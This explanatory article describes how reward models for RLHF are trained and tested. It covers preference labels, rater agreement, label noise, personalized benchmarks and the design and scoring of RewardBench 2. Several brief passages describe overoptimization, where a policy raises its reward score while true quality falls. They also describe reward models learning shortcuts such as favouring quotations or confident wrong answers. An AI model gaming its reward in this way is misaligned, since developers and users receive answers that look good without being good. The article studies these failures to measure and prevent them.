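# Measuring Whether Reward Models Track Intended Quality

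## What a reward model does and what it is supposed to track

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which developers use as a stand-in for the answer's quality. They use the score to choose among several answers to one prompt and to train the language model that writes the answers. This training is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgments of answers, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score higher. Intended quality is what developers or users want from an answer, whether or not anyone can measure it. A reward model is useful to the extent that its score tracks intended quality, which is harder to check than it first appears.

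### Why developers train a scorer

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer that the policy writes during training, and a run can go through thousands or even millions of batches of answers, according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. No team can pay people to read them all. Lambert's example of a small contract for human comparisons runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments and then scores a much larger number of answers, so no person inspects most of its scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work by training software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using only non-experts' choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the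 agents' interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours.

Developers also use reward models because, for many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, although people can often tell which of two answers is better. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that earlier researchers trained text generators on formulas measuring word overlap with a reference text, and that the generators learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Developers may not need a reward model trained on preferences when a program can check the result. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open language model, describes using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. Reward models are still widely used. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the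 Chinese developer DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using reward models tailored to each field's criteria for success.

Researchers were late to start evaluating reward models. Gehrmann points out that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that did much to establish RLHF for language models, contains no evaluation of its reward model.

### From preference pairs to scores

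Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, and a person called a rater labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Labels can also come from domain experts, another AI system or an automatic checker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the source of the labels determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. Both answers may be wrong, in which case "chosen" means only that the rater found that answer less bad. Raters sometimes rank more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

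To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends on the two strengths alone. With scores r_A and r_B, the chance is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

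Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model implies a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance is 50% for a gap of zero, about 88% for a gap of 2.0, and about 95% for a gap of 3.0.

In the standard design, developers take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number after the last token of the answer. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average of the following loss over all the pairs:

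$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where x is the prompt and y an answer. If the rater chose A in the example above, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B it is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is correspondingly larger. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

With this loss, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how predictable the raters' vote was, which is different from how much better one answer is. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the loss is lowest when A scores almost exactly 1.0 higher than B, whatever the reason for the other 27 votes. A near-unanimous preference for slightly tidier formatting therefore produces a wide gap, while a split vote over a serious factual error produces a narrow one.

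The other feature is that only differences between scores matter. Scores of 102 and 101 imply the same 73% probability as scores of 2 and 1. Since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. A developer therefore can't tell from a score of 2.0 on a question about tax law and 1.5 on a request for a poem which answer is better of its kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device", and recommends judging it by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration (whether its 73% predictions come true 73% of the time) and the behaviour of the models trained on it.

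Developers fit the score to reproduce comparisons between existing answers, but then use it to train a policy that writes new ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this mismatch can lead to worse policies.

Some reward models, called generative reward models, are language models that judge answers by writing a verdict, often with reasoning. Training requires a number, so developers have to convert the verdict into one. *RRC* (2026), a paper on this conversion, describes the usual method, in which developers prompt the judge with the new answer and a reference answer. The reward is the probability that the judge names the new answer as better. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a judge of this type, trained with much the same loss as an ordinary reward model.

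Whether reward models that return only a number judge better than language-model judges depends on the test and the year. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, number-only models ranked highest. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the leading number-only model scored 84.1 and the best language-model judge scored 82.1. Both types raise the same questions about intended quality.

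### Selecting answers and training the policy

The simpler of the two uses is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt when they tested reward models in this role. Selection is harder than ranking pairs because the reward model must score the best answer above every other one, and the reward models tested in *RMGAP* did markedly worse at it. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the winning answers, which is called rejection sampling.

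Training by policy gradient changes the model itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that the answer becomes more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The algorithms differ mainly in how they work out "better than expected":

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second large model, the value function, to predict the score. It also cuts off an update once the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) has moved a set distance in the intended direction.
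- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no second model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the average of the others.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compares scores within a group of answers, and combines this with limits on the size of updates like those in PPO.

RLOO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average score of the other answers from its own score. Suppose four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The other three answers average 0.67 for the first answer, so its advantage is +1.33 and training makes it more likely. The second answer's score equals the average of the other three, so its advantage is 0 and its score does not push its probability up or down. The last two answers each have an advantage of −0.67 and become less likely. If all four had the same score, every advantage would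 be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the scores.

Left to itself, this process can carry the policy a long way from the model that the developers started with, into kinds of answer that no rater has ever compared. The standard brake is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the current policy π and the starting model π_ref it is

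$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

that is, the average over the policy's own answers of how much more likely they have become, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two models write the same answers with the same probabilities. Training then aims to maximize the average score minus λ times this divergence, where the developers set λ. An answer that is now ten times as likely as at the start contributes log 10, or about 2.3. With λ at 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used in their main PPO runs, that takes about 0.12 off the reward for the answer.

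The penalty carries no information about quality, so it limits movement in every direction, good or bad. Lambert adds that it has become less common, since many teams that train reasoning models on checkable tasks switch it off. Researchers can compute the same divergence for best-of-N selection, which lets them compare how strongly the two methods optimize the score.

### The chain from intention to trained policy

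Raters' labels are a proxy for intended quality, and the reward model's score is a proxy for the labels. The policy is then trained using the score. Any one of these three links can fail while the other two hold.

A tenant might paste a ten-page rental contract into a chat window and ask how much notice they must give before moving out. Page two sets the notice period at two months, but a clause on page nine raises it to three months during the first year. The tenant moved in less than a year ago, so the right answer is three months.

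**From intention to labels.** The raters are in a hurry, find the sentence on page two, and mark the fluent answer that says "two months" as better. The reward model reproduces their choices accurately and the policy learns from it efficiently, but the tenant still gets the wrong date because the labels were wrong. More time would fix the raters' mistake here, but in some tasks raters could not check the answer however long they had.

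**From labels to score.** This time the raters read all ten pages and label correctly. But in the pairs they see, the correct answers usually quote a clause and the wrong ones usually do not. Quotation predicts the label well, so the reward model learns to give high scores to answers with quotations. On a new contract, an answer that quotes the wrong clause scores higher than a correct answer with no quotation.

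Suppose the labels are right and the reward model always scores "three months" above "two months", but by much less than the gaps it produces on other prompts. Such a small difference barely affects training, and the finished policy still says "two months". *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that learning can be extremely slow in such conditions even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Best-of-N selection would not have this problem with the same scores, because it uses only their order.

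A single failure can involve more than one link. Under strong optimization, the policy may produce answers unlike any in the labelled pairs, for which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls (overoptimization). This failure belongs to both the second and third links, because the fault is in the score but appears only because of what the policy does.

Different tests examine different links, and each needs something to play the part of the truth:

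| Link | Test | What serves as the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to labels | Compare ordinary raters' labels with better-informed ones | Experts, extra time, or an answer key |
| Labels to score | Measure accuracy on preference pairs held back from training | The labels on those pairs |
| Labels to score | Change one feature of an answer and watch the score | The experimenter's view of whether that feature should matter |
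| Score to policy | Train or select with several reward models and compare the results | A separate benchmark or a panel of raters |
| Score to policy | Measure how the score behaves on the policy's own answers | Fresh labels for ranking; none for the spread of scores |
| The whole chain | Optimize hard against the score and track a second measure | Fresh human judgments, or another reward model |

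The difficulty lies in the right-hand column. Razin and colleagues formally define a reward model as accurate on a pair of answers if it ranks them in the same order as the "ground truth reward", a function that encodes what people want. They say this function is "not directly accessible", which is why people train reward models. A test therefore needs a substitute for it. For the factual questions in their benchmark, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer independently, kept a label only where the two agreed, and checked a sample by hand. Other researchers treat a second reward model as the truth for the length of an experiment. They then know the true score of every answer exactly, but they are studying a standard that no user ever held.

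Substitutes can also agree with one another for the wrong reasons. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles and compared the answers with existing human labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, whereas human raters had agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Yet no model matched the human labels on more than 74% of the summaries. Gehrmann takes the high agreement as a sign that the two models relied on similar features of the text. Another possible explanation is that they were often right where the human labels were wrong, and the agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

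## Choosing the labels that define a better answer

When a test treats labels as the truth, any mistakes in them lower the score of a reward model that avoids those mistakes and raise the score of one that repeats them. No source of labels is best for every kind of answer.

### Sources of labels

The cheapest human labels are votes from people who are already reading the answers, such as members of a forum or users of a public chatbot site. Benchmarks such as Preference Proxy Evaluations use these votes because they are plentiful and concern questions that real people asked. But the tester rarely knows who voted or whether they checked anything. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how many labels are wrong in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.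 Cleanlab flagged 48% of the samples in SHP, which comes from online forums, and 39% in HH-RLHF, an early crowd-worker dataset, but less than 7% in each of the other three. These percentages are not true error rates, because Cleanlab also flags correct labels that the model fails to predict. If a two-way label were wrong 48% of the time, it would carry almost no information.

Trained raters cost more, but their judgments are better documented. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English. Three to five raters judged each pair independently, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and wrote a short reason. Raters could search the web but not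 use language models. During training, raters may also learn the habits of the company that manages them. The multilingual raters worked for a different company from the rest and gave more cautious verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect the companies' training caused this difference, although easier prompts could also explain it.

Domain experts can catch errors that other raters miss, but their grading is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare finished work in their own field, such as documents and slides. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the set they graded has only 220 tasks.

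Automatic checks avoid fatigue and taste. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests, as *RMGAP* does for its mathematics and coding items. But the label then covers only what the program tests. A correct final answer can follow from faulty working, and code that passes every test can still be unreadable.

Agreement between several model judges is a common substitute, and it works to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors of three language-model judges on long research reports. Qwen3-235B made over 80% of the errors caused by faulty background knowledge, and DeepSeek-V3 made about 80% of those caused by a preference for headings and other structure. A vote among different models would reduce such errors, since each kind comes mainly from one model.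 But in more than 60% of the wrong judgments, the judge had weighed qualities other than those the benchmark rewarded. All three models did this at about the same rate, so a vote would leave most of these errors in place.

A written rubric makes the standard explicit. In HealthBench, a medical test that *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes, each rubric entry has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the answer met it. Whoever writes the rubric decides the label by choosing the criteria and weights. One question in Liu and colleagues' benchmark asks how reinforcement learning for small language models compares with distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs. The rubric gives the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. One report explained this and earned 10 of 18 points. The other earned 6, although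 it was the only one to give experimental evidence that reinforcement learning helps small models. All three judges preferred the report with the experimental evidence. Liu and colleagues count that as an error by the judges, but a reader who thinks the evidence matters more might side with them.

Rubrics can also record the reasons for a preference, which a preference label leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a judge choosing between two answers can easily pick the right one for unreliable reasons. They turn people's written critiques into lists of points that a sound judgment should cover. However, critiques are expensive, and only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs had one.

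### How often raters agree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. It can look high when one label is very common, so researchers often use a kappa statistic:

$$\kappa = \frac{a_o - a_e}{1 - a_e},$$

where a_o is the observed agreement and a_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on how well the source text supported a legal answer, but 86% of the answers received the label "fully supported". Judges who gave out labels at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time, so kappa comes to a little under 0.4. For graded scales there is a weighted version, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

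Published agreement figures depend heavily on which annotations the researchers removed first. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa for helpfulness of 0.465 in the first round of collection, 0.706 after stricter quality control, and 0.791 after final processing. The team and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations in the process. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues restored the disputed pairs, inferred each rater's preferred answer from the helpfulness scores, and got a kappa of 0.389. The values near 0.9 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* also come after filtering. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those differed too much.

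The form of the question also matters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged the aesthetic quality of images and agreed more when they compared two images than when they rated each image separately.

| Task | Raters | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished professional work | Experts in the occupation | 71%, with half credit when only one rater calls a tie | Patwardhan and colleagues |
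| Long research reports, ranked | Three PhD-level raters | 63% at first, about 85% after discussion | Liu and colleagues |
| Open-ended chat (MultiPref dataset) | Four per pair | Weighted kappa 0.27, disputed pairs included | Zhang and colleagues |
| Open-ended chat (HelpSteer2 dataset) | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa 0.39, disputed pairs included | Zhang and colleagues |
| General chat, science, code | Trained or specialist raters | Weighted kappa 0.89 to 0.90, after filtering | Wang and colleagues |
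| Chat in languages other than English | Fluent speakers | Weighted kappa 0.86, after filtering | Wang and colleagues |
| Aesthetic quality of images | Five annotators | Kappa 0.37 for comparisons, 0.31 for ratings | *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* |

The percentages and kappas are on different scales, so readers can't use the table to rank these tasks by difficulty. Agreement also depends on how strong the models being judged are. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the work of weaker models, which was easiest to distinguish from the human professional's. Raters who agree about the output of last year's models may therefore agree less about this year's.

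### How wrong labels cap the score

Suppose that every pair has one correct label, that the test labels are right with probability q, and that the reward model ranks a pair correctly with probability p. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured agreement is

$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

With q = 0.8, a perfect reward model scores 80%. One that is 90% accurate scores 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. To recover the true accuracy, a tester can solve for p:

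$$p = \frac{a + q - 1}{2q - 1}.$$

For a score of 74% and q = 0.8, this gives an accuracy of 0.54/0.6, or 90%. The result is sensitive to q. The same score would imply an accuracy of 98% if the labels were right 75% of the time, and 84% if they were right 85% of the time.

A tester can estimate q from the agreement between raters. Two equally accurate raters with independent errors agree with probability q² + (1−q)², so the 71% agreement between Patwardhan and colleagues' experts implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. Their automated grader matched the experts in 66% of comparisons, which implies an accuracy of about 75%. These figures are rough because the experts could also declare ties. Using more raters raises the cap. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

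That condition often fails. Suppose the raters are wrong on 20 pairs out of 100, each time because they preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A reward model trained on labels from the same people may learn to reward confidence and make exactly the same 20 mistakes. Its true accuracy is 80%, but it scores 100%, well above the 80% that a perfect model would get. The general formula is

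$$a = p + q - 1 + 2c,$$

where c is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the label are both wrong. Independence fixes c at (1−p)(1−q), but a reward model that has learned the raters' errors has a larger c.

In this example the inverted formula returns an accuracy of 133%, which the tester can at least see is impossible. The mistake is harder to notice when the model shares only some of the raters' errors. If the model is wrong on 20 pairs and shares ten of those errors with the raters, it scores 80%, and the formula returns an accuracy of 100%.

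Some overlap is likely. Pan and colleagues show that the expected training loss on an item is a weighted sum of the loss against the true label and the loss against wrong labels, where the weight on the second is the chance that the item is mislabelled. Scattered labelling errors therefore have little influence, but on items that raters usually mislabel, training pulls the model towards their mistake. Holding back some pairs for testing doesn't help if the same raters labelled them. The tester needs labels from people who are unlikely to share the error, and such people are hardest to find for work that the available raters cannot check. Shared errors also distort the estimate of q, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

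### Noise and real disagreement

The calculation above assumes that each pair has a correct label, but many pairs don't have one. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) separates random errors around a true value from cases with no single true label. More labels bring the average closer to the truth when the errors are random, but when there is no single true label, they only give a better estimate of how opinion divides. If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the majority label is a reasonable guess at the truth in the first case, but using it in the second discards the preferences of the other 40.

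Zhang and colleagues found that raters chose different winners in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting disagreements where nobody had more than a slight preference. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing several causes for each. Answer length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6), so the exact shares are uncertain, but careless labelling clearly does not explain most of the disagreement.

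Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of votes for each answer as a "soft label" instead of the majority verdict. A tester can do the same and check whether the model gives an answer a probability near 60% of being preferred when 60% of raters chose it.

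A tester can find out which kind of disagreement is present by asking the same rater again later, supplying missing information, or letting the raters talk. When Liu and colleagues let raters talk, agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. Some of the initial disagreement was therefore not a matter of fixed taste, although a rater may also simply give way to a colleague. Liu and colleagues discarded the cases that remained unsettled, which makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases on which informed people continue to differ.

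### Testing one scorer on people who want different things

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asked, so it can account for people's different preferences only if the prompt reveals them. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this, one with preferences mostly hidden from the reward model and the other with preferences made clear in the prompt.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came from a different user and had a short rubric of what that user wanted. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the chosen answer to follow the rubric and the rejected answer to avoid it. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's wishes on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the chosen answers about 4.9 and the rejected answers about 1.5.

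In the main test, the reward models had neither the rubric nor any information about the user. The best of them, again Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72% to 76% depending on the subject. Given the rubric and the user's history, the same model scored 98% to 99%, so the pairs have clear answers for a judge who knows what the user wants. Adding only a record of the user's earlier questions lowered the scores of general-purpose reward models. Their scores recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separately trained model first turned that record into a predicted rubric.

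Ma and colleagues explain that models do better than chance without any information about the user because personal wishes partly overlap with what most people like, such as clear and practical advice. General quality probably contributes too. The paper describes the two answers as equal in general quality, but its raters scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. A simple classifier given only style features also picked out the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. An accuracy of 75% therefore overstates how well these models capture individual users' preferences.

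Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark lead to better answers in use. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for PPO training. Both were higher than the correlations for two earlier personalized benchmarks, but with only six reward models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both uses.

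*RMGAP* puts the user's preference in the prompt and controls for general quality more tightly. Each of its 1,097 items starts with one request and four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal definition goes with a prompt from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, chatty explanation goes with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Each answer is therefore the right choice for only one of the four prompts. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order would score exactly 50% on pairwise comparisons and 25% on picking the best of four.

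Against those baselines, the best of 24 reward models reached 70% on pairs, and the best result for picking from four was 49%. One older model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50% and 25%, the same as it would have by ignoring the prompt. *RMGAP* also includes two paraphrases of every prompt and measures how often all three versions produce the same ranking of the four answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model on pairs, produced the same ranking 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four answers at once, was almost as accurate on pairs but ranked consistently only 16% of the time.

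The preferences in *RMGAP* concern style, and language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the results may not carry over to real users. Still, the two benchmarks suggest that better training could raise the score when the prompt shows what the person wants, as in *RMGAP*, but that otherwise, as in the main test of *Personalized RewardBench*, the reward model needs information that training on more pairs cannot supply.

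### What the tester must decide and record

A label is hard to interpret unless the tester has decided whose judgment it represents, what the raters are judging, and how much time and information they have. Whose judgment should count depends on where the model will be used. Gehrmann argues that judgments such as when to refuse a request depend on the application and its policies, and questions how useful general benchmarks are for reward models built around such judgments. The tester also needs to define what raters are judging, because a rater asked which answer is better may be weighing accuracy, tone and length together.

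Reading time is easy to record but harder to interpret, because a long reading time can reflect care or indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read before they chose between two answers. Raters who agreed with one another re-read more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the answers more.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a usable record. To check an automated grader, three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged whether a model's answers met each criterion. None of them saw the others' judgments or the grader's. When the researchers compared one physician with the other two, a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. A tester should also keep every individual vote from before filtering, since the kappa for HelpSteer2 roughly doubled between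 the unfiltered and final data.

For the tenant's question about the rental contract, one tester might record that two housing lawyers read all ten pages without a time limit and judged only whether the notice period was correct. Another tester might ask forty tenants to spend a minute choosing the more helpful reply. Even if both sets of labels were collected honestly and carefully, the same reward model could do well on one and badly on the other.

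## Building and reading a pairwise accuracy test

The usual way to test a reward model against a set of labels is to measure its pairwise accuracy on preference pairs it was not trained on. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Its meaning depends on where the prompts and answers came from, which items the tester discarded, and how the tester averaged the results.

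*RewardBench*, published by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues in 2024, set the pattern for pairwise accuracy tests. Each item is a preference pair, and the reason for the label is often subtle but checkable, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. According to the leaderboard's Hugging Face page, the researchers kept 2,985 of 5,123 candidate prompts, many from existing tests of language models, and sorted them into Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. They controlled difficulty by varying the gap in quality between the two answers. In an easy pair from the chat test MT-Bench, an answer graded 10 out of 10 was paired with one graded 1. In a hard pair, an answer graded 7 or 8 was paired with one graded 5 or 6. When the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched the leaderboard, three of the top five models were language models that developers had fine-tuned directly on preference pairs, without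 a separate reward model.

### Constructing RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues presented the successor, RewardBench 2, at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, whose website lists it as *RewardEval*. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests that people typed into a chatbot and agreed to share. The researchers used classifiers to rate the quality and identify the topic of such requests, assembled about 3,000 good prompts, and cut these down by hand. They also compared the prompts with twenty popular language-model tests to ensure none overlapped. If a reward-model benchmark shares prompts with the tests of the finished policy, training on those prompts may raise both scores, which would make the benchmark look more predictive than it is.

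Except in the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and what makes an answer right differs by domain:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Check on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then a person |
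| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a harmful request | Rubrics, then a person |
| Focus | 495 | It responds to the question that the user asked | A person checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | A person |

The answers come from 20 language models and from human writers. The mix matters because reward models tend to favour text from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues showed this using 977 prompts and answers from eight models. Reward models built on Llama, for example, ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did. A benchmark with answers from a single family would favour reward models built on that family.

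For Focus, a language model produced the wrong answers by rewriting each prompt slightly and answering the altered version. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the three wrong answers discuss the bomb's environmental effects, its effect on international relations, and public opinion about it. For instruction following, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so the researchers did not have to decide whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint is better than a good answer that breaks it.

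Filtering affects which mistakes the benchmark can detect. For Factuality, the researchers kept an item only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, which removed about 30% of the items. If only one model detected an error, the item could be dropped, and if both missed it, the benchmark could count a wrong answer as right. The Safety items have a different gap. As Malik and colleagues describe them, the right answer is always a refusal and the three wrong ones comply, so a reward model that preferred every refusal would score close to 100%. The first RewardBench could detect this bias because it included 250 prompts that sound dangerous but should be answered.

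In every domain but Ties, a reward model earns a point only if it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones. Random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on pairs, which leaves more room between a weak model and chance. The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, and Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. The researchers tested language-model judges in two ways, asking them to pick the best of the four answers or to grade each one from 1 to 10, and reported whichever score was higher. Judges often gave several answers the same grade, and a two-way tie for first place earned half a point.

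### Scoring questions with several right answers

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model has no good reason to care which one it gets. The Ties domain measures whether the model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether it treats the correct answers alike. If c stands for a correct answer and w for a wrong one, the first condition is

$$\min_c r(c) > \max_w r(w),$$

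and the second is that the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones:

$$\min_c r(c) - \max_w r(w) \;>\; \max_c r(c) - \min_c r(c).$$

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. The gap between "green" and "brown" is 1.6 and the spread between "red" and "green" is 0.4, so both conditions hold. If the model instead gives them 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5, it still ranks them correctly, but the gap is only 0.5 and the spread is 3.0. A policy trained on these scores would gain far more from switching from "green" to "red" than from switching from "brown" to "green". It would learn to say "red" every time, although no user wanted that. Ordinary pairwise accuracy can't detect this fault because it ignores the size of the score differences. The domain score is a weighted combination of the two measures.

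### Reading a score

These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues published, in percent. The asterisks mark language-model judges.

| Model | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b* | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
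| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4* | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.2 | 94.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 70.5 | 40.3 | 75.8 |

The models in this table date from 2025 or earlier. By August 2026, a catalogue at Stanford's AIMS lab listed 188 test subjects on 1,824 of the benchmark's items and marked the benchmark as not yet saturated.

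These scores look low compared with pairwise accuracy, partly because of the format. To pick the best of four answers, a reward model has to score it above each of the other three. If the model gets each comparison right with probability 0.9, and the comparisons are independent, it gets all three right with probability 0.9³, or 73%. Under the same assumption, a model that is right on 80% of pairs would pick the best of four 51% of the time.

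The three comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same right answer. An answer that beats one rival probably has a high score and will beat the others too. A model that guesses picks the right answer out of four 25% of the time, but cubing its 50% accuracy on pairs gives 12.5%. Cubing therefore tends to underestimate accuracy, and the model with 90% on pairs would score between 73% and 90%. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. The change of format could account for much of that drop even if the content were no harder.

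Small domains also make the scores imprecise. For a proportion p measured on n items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Claude Opus 4 scored 42% on the 160 instruction-following items, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so its true rate on prompts of this kind could be anywhere from 34% to 50%. Its lead of 1.6 points over Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is too small to show which model is better. The top model's overall average has a margin of about 2 points, nearly all of it from the three domains with fewer than 200 prompts, and the gap between first and second place is also 2 points. Because all the models judged the same items, a tester with the item-level results can compare two models better by looking only at the items on which they differ than by comparing margins.

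The average can also hide the differences that matter most to a developer. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same starting model on different preference data, and their averages were close, at 63.5 and 66.7. But the first scored 74% on Factuality and 71% on Focus, while the second scored 63% and 94%. A developer who wants to score maths answers would do better with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with the model at the top of the table.

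### When a high score stops meaning much

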